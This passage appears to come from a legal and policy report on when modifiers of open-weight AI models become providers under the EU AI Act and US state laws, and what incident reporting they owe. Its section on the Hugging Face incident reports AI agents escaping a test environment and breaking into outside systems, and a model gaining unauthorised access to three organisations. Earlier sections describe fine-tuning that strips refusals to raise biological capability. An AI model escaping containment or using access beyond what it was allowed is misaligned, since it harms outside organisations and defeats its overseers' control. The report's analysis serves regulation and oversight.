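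Two modifiers can also spend very different amounts to give a model the same skill. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training a model to research questions online. Its model matched the average score of an earlier one, DR Tulu, after 140 training steps, compared with 1,900 for DR Tulu, and the whole project cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000. A compute threshold is more likely to catch the less efficient of two such modifiers, even if their models can do the same things.

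### Attempts to make a model dangerous

Most of these experiments measured useful skills, but OpenAI studied dangerous ones before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version to stop refusing harmful requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

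Fine-tuning raised scores substantially on many biology tests. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20 per cent. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four main biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 with web browsing.

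The cybersecurity training had little effect. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking exercises and tested it on a separate professional-level set, where its score rose slightly but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because the original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

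OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. This is some evidence that modifiers cannot easily turn a moderately capable model into a very dangerous one. But OpenAI was testing its own product before deciding whether to release it, and it had already given the model extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple. They also acknowledge that restoring the biology text filtered out of the original training might have added capability. They did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably understates what those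 models could do.

The study also doesn't show which side of the one-third threshold such an attacker would be on, because Wallace and colleagues give the budget in dollars, not as a share of the original compute. At $2.49 an hour, the price *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses for an Nvidia H100 chip, $1 million buys about 400,000 chip-hours, nearly three times what DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero together. Removing refusals alone would take far less compute. A modifier who did only that could expose most of the original model's knowledge of biology and stay well below the threshold.

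### Abilities the original model never had

Developers can try to prevent this by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a strict filter that rejected 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed topics and about as well on other topics.

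The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Previous safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within several hundred steps.

That is a big improvement, but the amount of fine-tuning was still tiny by the Commission's standards:

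(3 × 10⁸) ÷ (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.05 per cent

A modifier would need about 600 times as many tokens to reach a third of the original compute. The study therefore does not show how much of the missing knowledge a model could regain with between 0.05 and 33 per cent of that compute, and few modifiers would use enough to approach the threshold. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to build a weapon.

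O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary text with no special connection to biology. The filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge, but a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. So a modifier with no interest in biology can restore a dangerous capability by accident, and would have little reason to test for it.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning mainly selects among things a model can already do. But the software company Cursor reports in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that training raised both its coding model's average score and the model's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. That chance would not have risen if training only made the model choose its best existing solutions more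 often. The two views may both be right for different amounts of training, since Cursor used far more compute than most modifiers.

The disagreement matters because the Commission makes large modifiers responsible on the grounds that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of their changes. If low-compute fine-tuning mostly reveals abilities the model already has, the original provider can find them before release, as OpenAI tried to do. It has much less chance of foreseeing abilities that come from a modifier's data.

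### Changes that need little or no training

Some changes, such as merging models, need almost no compute of their own. Merging can spread problems as well as skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on merging and safety, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", by Hammoud and colleagues.

Tools and scaffolding do not change a model's weights. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for example by dividing a task among several copies of the model and storing their notes. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one such arrangement improved performance on a coding test by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. It required no extra training but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. Under Sun and colleagues' definitions, even a gain that large would not create a new model, because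 only the system has changed.

They can also defeat a safeguard in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a biology question, the models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A search tool could supply such passages automatically. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could look up the information directly, which limits how much the model adds. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

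A user can also increase the compute used in each run by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at run time can often replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Wallace and colleagues saw much less benefit. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores they examined, and they estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking exercises. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

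### A modifier that exceeded the threshold

At least one company appears to have passed the threshold by a wide margin. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the original, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

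If a quarter of the total training compute came from Moonshot, Cursor added three times the original amount, which is nine times what makes a modifier a provider. A modifier stays below the threshold only if the original model accounts for at least three quarters of the total, so the estimate would have to be badly wrong to change the result. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which would also put Cursor far above the threshold. Moonshot did not confirm the share, but in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) it referred to Cursor's "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

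Composer 2 may also be in the AI Act's top tier. Its total compute would be four times that of Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if the original used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and the usual formula gives the number of training tokens that would take it to that level:

(2.5 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³

That is about 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, an older model of broadly similar design, on 14.8 trillion, so the total could well be above the line. If it is, and Cursor places Composer 2 on the EU market, Cursor would have the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, including reporting serious incidents.

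Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a successor built on the same Kimi checkpoint with 25 times as many synthetic training tasks. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85 per cent, which would make Cursor's compute 17 times the threshold. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, which suggests that companies that can afford to pass the threshold may soon have little need for other developers' weights.

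The threshold arguably works well here, because Cursor has the money, staff and technical knowledge to test its model and report problems. But the compute figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. Cursor's published scores are for ordinary software engineering, so they cannot establish whether the extra training made the model much better at attacking computer systems. Outsiders also depend heavily on the modifier's honesty. Nobody else could readily have applied the test to Composer 2 until Cursor named the original model and gave its own share of the compute.

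### Compute as a proxy

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue in detail for using compute to decide which models regulators should examine. They point out that compute is easy to estimate in advance and that outsiders, such as cloud computing companies, can help verify the figure. Because more compute costs more money, a threshold mainly burdens well-funded organisations. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter, with tests of the model determining what its developer must do.

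Most of these advantages apply to modifiers too. Someone planning a small fine-tuning run can see from one division that it is far below the one-third threshold, without hiring a lawyer or a biologist. A rule based on capability would require thousands of small modifiers to investigate models that are mostly harmless, and many would presumably ignore it. A numerical threshold also leaves less to argue about. An industry lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, supports compute over the amount of data as the measure for now, because data quality matters more than volume.

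The one-third threshold is based on fine-tuning compute, but Heim and Koessler's main evidence concerns initial training. Established scaling laws relate the compute used in initial training to a model's performance, but no comparable law exists for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to count fine-tuning compute at all. They consider it impractical to measure again after every modification and usually too small to matter, at around 1 per cent of the original training compute and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of.

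The threshold can be wrong in both directions. A company that spends heavily on teaching a model a minor language or its in-house programming style becomes a provider even if the model is no more dangerous, while someone who removes a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars does not. For reporting dangerous capabilities, the second error is worse because it can leave no one with a duty to look for them, whereas the first mostly costs money.

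It is unclear how often the second error happens. The gpt-oss study suggests that small modifiers can easily expose knowledge a model already has but struggle to make the model much better at hacking. The gap therefore becomes more serious as the original models improve and have more knowledge to expose. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

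### Keeping the count low

A threshold also gives companies a reason to keep their compute totals down. Heim and Koessler think this is hard to do without making the model worse. Pistillo and Villalobos are less confident, because they estimate that using an existing model as a teacher can cut the compute needed for a new one by a factor of up to about ten, and that enlarging a trained model instead of starting again can save 20 to 76 per cent.

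The Commission's later guidelines partly address the problem by counting the compute used to produce any starting weights. But the count is narrower for models below the top tier, so a modifier could use a lot of compute to generate excellent training examples with a stronger model, then train on them briefly and count only the compute for that training.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a project that adapted two open-weight models to Cantonese. Its main reinforcement-learning stage used 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, compared with 327 for all the other training combined. In the smaller model, generating text took about 81 per cent of the time for a typical step, so a modifier that counted only the updates to the model could leave out most of the chip time. The effect on the official figure might be smaller, because that figure is measured in FLOP rather than chip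 time.

An honest error in estimating compute can matter as much as deliberate evasion. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin for estimates, so a modifier that used 40 per cent of the original compute could report 28 per cent and stay below the threshold. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), discusses how difficult it is to estimate compute for complex designs and to verify what developers report. It recommends that regulators review thresholds regularly so that they remain effective.

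### Judging a derivative by its behaviour

The obvious alternative is to compare the derivative directly with the original, as Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. Comparing answers question by question could reveal changes that cancel out in the total scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues see no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

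This approach would have given a much better picture of gpt-oss than compute did, because it would have shown a large change in answers about biological threats and almost none in professional hacking exercises. But the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. If a regulator scores 50 abilities and a modifier raises only virology, by 40 points, the average rises by just 0.8 points, which looks negligible. A test designed to find dangerous derivatives would have to examine dangerous abilities separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not set out to determine when a modification creates systemic risk.

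The tests also have weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a widely used biology test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25. Cursor complains that Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 scores almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 on a popular coding test, 73.3 against 74.9 per cent, and that some models have seen the answers in training. The lobbying paper supports giving companies the option of a capability-based approach, but warns that models quickly outgrow benchmarks and that no standard method exists.

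Behaviour is also difficult to predict, so a modifier could not be sure of its legal position until it had finished training. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model. They propose modifying models by measured amounts and then testing them to find out which simple measures best predict a change in behaviour. Such experiments could show whether one-third is anywhere near the right threshold.

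Testing would remain expensive for small modifiers. To build one of its biology tests, OpenAI had specialists write questions from laboratory procedures they had used, then recruited 12 people with doctorates to set a human baseline. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips. A modifier who also had to prepare a good test could easily spend more on the test than on changing the model.

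## What EU providers must report after the weights are released

A provider's duties under the AI Act continue after it publishes a model's weights, though publication makes several of them harder to carry out. The original provider of a top-tier model must still report serious incidents, and so must a modifier that has used enough compute to become the provider of a top-tier model. A modifier that has used less compute normally does not have to report anything about the model.

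The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. So a laboratory's finding that a derivative model could help someone make a weapon normally does not count as a serious incident if nobody has been hurt.

### What release does to the original provider's duties

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. According to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, the systemic risks include those that stem from "the use" of the model, with no requirement that the provider be the user.

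Most of the practical detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary rulebook that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter, written by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), defines the use of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", so a signatory has to consider what others do with its weights.

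If the risks of a model become unacceptable, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The precautions that matter for open weights therefore come before release. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. In their tests, they must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as the likely attackers would. For an open-weight model, that surely includes fine-tuning it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Samwald and colleagues suggest withholding the weights at first as one safeguard.

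The security duty largely ends once the weights are released. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, because theft is no longer a concern when anyone can download the weights. The duty to report serious incidents continues for the model's whole lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to include its use as well as its development and sale.

### Watching copies on other people's machines

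A signatory must monitor its model after release and gather information about what the model can do and how people use it. The Code lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, though they need not adopt them all. Some, such as analysing logs of inputs and outputs, work only for hosted models. Methods that suit open weights include searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use, collecting information about licence breaches, paying people who find flaws, and supporting academic research on the model.

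For incidents, signatories must also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, so they can't just wait for someone to contact them. But the Code sets no minimum effort, such as testing the most downloaded derivatives every month, and a provider could read many news reports without learning which model an attacker used.

Signatories must also make it easier for others to report serious incidents, either to the signatory or to the AI Office, by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". Samwald and colleagues list downstream modifiers first among these others, followed by companies that build on the model, users and other third parties. An open-weight provider could put a contact address on the download page, but the measure does not oblige a modifier to use it.

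A signatory must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Publishing the weights is one permitted way to give access, but it may not be enough if the provider has an internal version that never refuses requests and has published only a version that sometimes does.

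The signatory must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not using their access for activities that endanger the public. It also cannot normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. These limits protect evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities and publish their findings, and give the provider a fairly reliable way to learn about those capabilities.

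Samwald and colleagues define the monitoring as lasting until the model's "retirement" from being made available on the market. A provider could therefore take an old model off its download page and argue that it no longer has to monitor the model, even though thousands of copies remain in use. The provider would still have to report serious incidents, because the model's lifecycle includes use, but it would be less likely to find out about them.

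### Reporting a capability when nobody has been harmed

The EU duty closest to reporting a dangerous capability is the duty to keep a risk report up to date. Before placing a top-tier model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report must also describe reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning, it must update the report.

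In the virology example from the beginning, a small company made the derivative and a university laboratory tested it. The original provider reads the laboratory's paper. If its Model Report relied on the claim that modifiers could not cheaply teach the model such skills, the paper is a good reason to think the claim was wrong. The provider must then repeat its full risk assessment and revise the report. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it internally.

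This route has gaps, even for a provider that takes it seriously. The provider only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which could be months if it runs new biology tests. And if the original report assumed that modifiers would acquire the skill and still found the risk acceptable, the laboratory's result may not undermine that conclusion, so a pessimistic first report can lead to fewer later ones. That isn't necessarily bad, because the AI Office will have had the warning before release.

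The Code's examples of grounds for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities, "such as through further post-training". This example does not specify who does the training. Other examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the model or a similar one. A near miss is when a serious incident could have happened but did not, such as an attack that the police stopped. A laboratory test probably isn't a near miss, because nobody was about to be hurt.

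A similar model is one that the signatory assumes has materially similar capabilities, whether or not it has systemic risk. This covers a derivative that differs only slightly from the original. A derivative with a dramatic new ability is arguably no longer similar, so the example fits the most dangerous derivatives least well. For those derivatives, the provider would have to rely on the broader ground that its risk assessment now appears materially inaccurate.

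Signatories must also update the report every six months for their most capable models, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have stayed the same. The fact that published weights never change is a poor reason to skip these updates, because under the Code, new tools and more computing power at run time can also change what a model can do.

### Reporting harm

When harm has occurred, the Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the kind of harm:

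| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and suspecting a causal link "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. While the incident remains unresolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved when the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the related risks. That could take a very long time if the cause is released weights that the provider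 cannot recall.

The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the provider's response. The final report must also analyse the cause, including what the user typed, what the model produced and how anyone got round its safeguards. The provider of a downloaded model will rarely have this information. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record what they do not yet know, so a provider without logs must still send a report, even if it has little detail. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 5 November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

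The Act's list of harms, reproduced in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, does not include cybersecurity breaches. The European Commission added them by interpretation, describing them as serious breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Samwald and colleagues' wording in the Code is broader and covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to, including cyberattacks. If criminals use an open-weight model to break into a company's network and copy its files, one can argue under the Commission's wording that the breach concerned the company's network, not the security of the model. Under the Code's wording, the provider should report the breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

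### The Hugging Face incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes such a breach. On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible ran on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says the models had escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. The paper concludes that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one for future incidents. The breach fits the cybersecurity category well, and it counts even without deaths or power outages. An incident caused only by an unreleased model would be harder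 to bring under the Act, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, describes a dispute among legal experts over whether the Act applied. After finding the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, the AI Office asked OpenAI for more information about the breach and asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

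A later case shows how much room a company has to decide that an incident is not serious enough to report. OpenAI did not file a formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

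Even the Hugging Face case would probably have gone differently with open weights. OpenAI was running the models itself and could connect them to the attack within days of Hugging Face's announcement. If a stranger had run the same agent on a downloaded derivative, Hugging Face would have seen the same intrusion, but the evidence of which model was behind it would have been on the attacker's computer, and the original provider's five-day reporting period might never have started.

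The AI Office's enforcement since August has so far done little to clarify what providers must report after release. Its requests to companies cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", in the words of Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Bot Mutiny. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute cites an MLex report that Meta also received a request. Meta would find a question about monitoring hard to answer because it has published the weights of many models. But the incidents that the AI Office is known to have asked about reportedly happened during the companies' own tests, so a decision on them might not settle anything about derivatives.

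### Providers that have not signed the Code

The Code binds only its signatories. In August 2025, the European Commission (2025) published a list of signatories that included Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Many of the most widely modified models therefore came from companies outside the Code at that time.

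Those companies still have the duties in Article 55 if they place a top-tier model on the EU market. They must use other adequate means to show the European Commission that they comply, such as comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. The Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications made to their models over the whole lifecycle. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to it and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

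A company outside the Code must report a serious incident without undue delay, but it has no fixed deadline. It also has no express duty to send the AI Office a revised Model Report when someone discovers a dangerous capability in a derivative. The Commission could request the same information under its own powers, but it would first have to know of a reason to ask.

### A modifier above the threshold

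A modifier that becomes the provider of a top-tier model must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model as top-tier, according to RGPD's *Article 52*, and can fine the modifier for failing to notify. If the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk, the modifier must notify it again after any substantial change in the facts behind that decision.

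The modifier may have to send the notice before anyone has tested the model, so the notice is not a warning of danger. If the modifier has signed the Code, it must finalize its risk management framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office a Model Report by the release date. It then has the same monitoring and incident duties for its derivative as the original provider has for the original model. These duties are easier to carry out if the modifier keeps the derivative on its own servers than if it publishes the new weights.

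Under the Code, a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A modifier could try to qualify by comparing its derivative with the original, but it would need all the information required for a full risk assessment of the original, which the downloaded weights alone are unlikely to provide. The derivative must also score no higher than the original on the relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A modifier that used a third of the original compute to train the model on a minor language might meet this condition, but one that used it to make the model better at science or programming probably won't.

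The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk may also change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". Raising it would release some large modifiers, and the original providers of some models they build on, from the reporting duty altogether.

### A modifier below the threshold

A modifier that uses less compute is normally not a provider, so it has no duty to notify the Commission, write a Model Report or report serious incidents involving the model. This holds even if it tests the modified model, finds a dangerous capability and publishes the weights anyway.

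A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model may have reporting duties if it also builds an AI system. Article 73 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents*) requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. If a firm fine-tunes an open-weight model to sort job applications and the system unlawfully rejects disabled applicants, the firm may have to report the incident, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

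This duty does little to get dangerous capabilities reported. A system is classed as high-risk because of its purpose, and most companies would not declare helping novices with virology as a purpose. As with models, the duty also requires actual harm. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Harm done by a derivative

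Suppose someone downloads a top-tier open-weight model and removes its refusals in an afternoon. Another person uses the modified model to plan a poisoning that kills several people. The modifier used very little compute and has no duty to report. The original provider learns of the case from a newspaper article that names the modified model. Whether the provider must report depends on whether this counts as an incident involving its own model, and neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines directly address that question.

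The wording gives some support to a duty. The European Commission defines a serious incident as any incident or malfunctioning of a model that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed harms. The word "indirectly" suggests that a harm can count even if other people's actions come in between. In draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) explains the phrase with a but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the system. The draft expressly excludes incidents involving general-purpose models, but it uses the same phrase. Without the original model there would have been no derivative, and perhaps no poisoning. The Code also supports a duty, since reports should cover the "involvement" of the signatory's model. The final report should also cover any safeguards that someone circumvented, so deliberate misuse is evidently not excluded.

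But "indirectly" describes the link between the incident and the harm, not whose model had the incident. A but-for test would also need a limit, because without one the original provider would have to report harm done by any descendant of its model, including one that another company had trained with ten times the original compute.

The lifecycle rule sets one limit on the reporting duty. Someone who runs an unmodified copy is using the provider's model, so harm from that copy is clearly reportable. The rule is less helpful for copies that outsiders have modified. Supporters of a wider duty can argue that a lightly modified copy may still be the original model under the significant-change test. They can also cite the Code's glossary, under which one model may have many versions, including fine-tuned versions and versions with few or no safeguards. The glossary does not require the signatory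 to have made these versions, although elsewhere the Code mostly seems to refer to the signatory's own.

A modification large enough to cross the threshold creates a separate model, and the modifier, as its provider, must report its incidents. This is a fairly convincing reason not to require the original provider to report them too. Requiring full reports from both companies would mostly duplicate work, though the original provider may know things about the underlying model that the modifier does not.

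Below the threshold, the argument that the original provider need not report is weaker. The provider can still argue that it neither made the derivative nor put it on the market, and cannot control it. Those are good reasons not to blame it for the deaths, but they are less persuasive as reasons not to report, because the reporting duty covers relevant information and possible corrective measures, and the provider has some of both. Samwald and colleagues also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

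The rules are probably best read as requiring the original provider to report when its model's abilities contributed materially to the harm. In the poisoning case, fine-tuning removed the refusals but the knowledge came from the original training, so the provider should report. If the modifier had supplied the knowledge by training on toxicology papers that the provider had deliberately filtered out, the duty to report would be much more doubtful. This distinction makes sense but is hard to apply within ten days, and the amount of compute does not show whether the knowledge came from the provider or the modifier. The AI Office or a court could well draw the line elsewhere.

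A signatory that decides the incident was not its own would still have to consider whether the deaths undermine its Model Report, which they very likely would. The AI Office would then learn of the case, but later and in a different document. If the original provider has not signed the Code, whether it tells the AI Office anything may depend on whether it considers the incident its own.

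## Who counts as a frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois place the duty to report on frontier developers, a category that depends on training compute. A company that trains a model from scratch with more than 10²⁶ operations clearly qualifies. Someone who downloads such a model and briefly fine-tunes it probably doesn't, at least in California and New York, though the wording is open to dispute. For many derivatives the question doesn't yet arise, because several of the best-known open-weight models were trained with well under 10²⁶ operations.

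### The definitions side by side

All three laws define a foundation model as an AI model with broad training data, a general-purpose design and many possible uses, and count it as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. California's definitions, as AGORA reproduces them, match the New York State Senate's text almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's thresholds closely track those in the other two laws, but it worded the definition of a frontier developer differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a whole as closely tracking the other two.

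| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training | Same | Same |
| Frontier developer | Person who has trained one, or begun to, and "has used, or intends to use" the required compute | Same | Person who trains one, or begins to, "using computing power that meets" the specification |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
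| Territorial reach | No clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | No general clause |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic AI research at accredited institutions in the state | No exemption |

The threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a model can be in the EU's systemic-risk category and outside all three state laws. The states count both integer and floating-point operations, and they include later training as well as the original run. The laws do not specify whether to count compute used to generate training data, so a developer in California has to decide for itself. The European Commission has explained when that compute counts in the EU.

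A derivative also has to be a foundation model. Someone who retrained a general model to do nothing but design viruses could argue that the result is no longer "designed for generality of output". If that argument succeeded, the laws would not cover an especially worrying derivative, although fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's general abilities in place.

California and New York cover a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one years ago and nothing since is still a frontier developer. Illinois uses the present tense, "trains". A company that stopped training before the Illinois law takes effect in 2027 could argue that it isn't covered, even if thousands of people still run its published weights, though a court might well reject that argument.

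New York's territorial clause probably excludes few open-weight models, because weights that New Yorkers can download presumably count as deployed in the state, wherever the developer is based. As Gluck notes, California's law has no such limit, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for use beyond the state. Illinois places a territorial limit only on its filing requirement, which applies to large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. Even where these laws apply, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing or Hangzhou with no American office.

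### Whose compute counts

The laws refer to compute in two places, one of which is the definition of a frontier model. The total there includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a model's training into stages. If it trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes the finished model a frontier model.

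In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who also "has used, or intends to use" at least the required compute to train it.

Suppose a start-up with three employees downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with 10²⁰. On one reading of the definitions, the original compute counts towards the start-up's total. The derivative's compute includes the original run, so the derivative is a frontier model, and the start-up trained it. The condition on how much compute the developer must have used refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include the rule that adds the original run. The start-up would then become a frontier developer by adding one two-millionth of the original compute, and would have to publish a transparency report before releasing its model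 and report critical safety incidents afterwards.

The alternative is to count only the start-up's own compute. The start-up used 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of what the definition requires, and another company used the rest. Under this reading, the start-up isn't a frontier developer, even though its derivative may still be a frontier model.

The own-compute reading fits the text better. The subject of "has used" is the person, and it would be strange to say that the start-up used computing power that another company had consumed before the start-up downloaded the model. The inheritance reading also makes the condition almost redundant, because anyone who had trained a frontier model would meet it automatically, and courts generally try to give every clause some effect.

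Supporters of inheritance have a partial answer. A developer halfway through a training run has not yet used 10²⁶ operations, so the legislature needed the words "intends to use" to cover it. The whole condition might exist for that case, but this doesn't explain why the legislature also wrote "has used".

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions so that "frontier developer" covers developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature evidently thought that someone could develop a frontier model without being at the frontier, and a small fine-tuner is the obvious example. In its findings, the legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It accepted that their models might become dangerous and that it might have to pass another law if they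 did.

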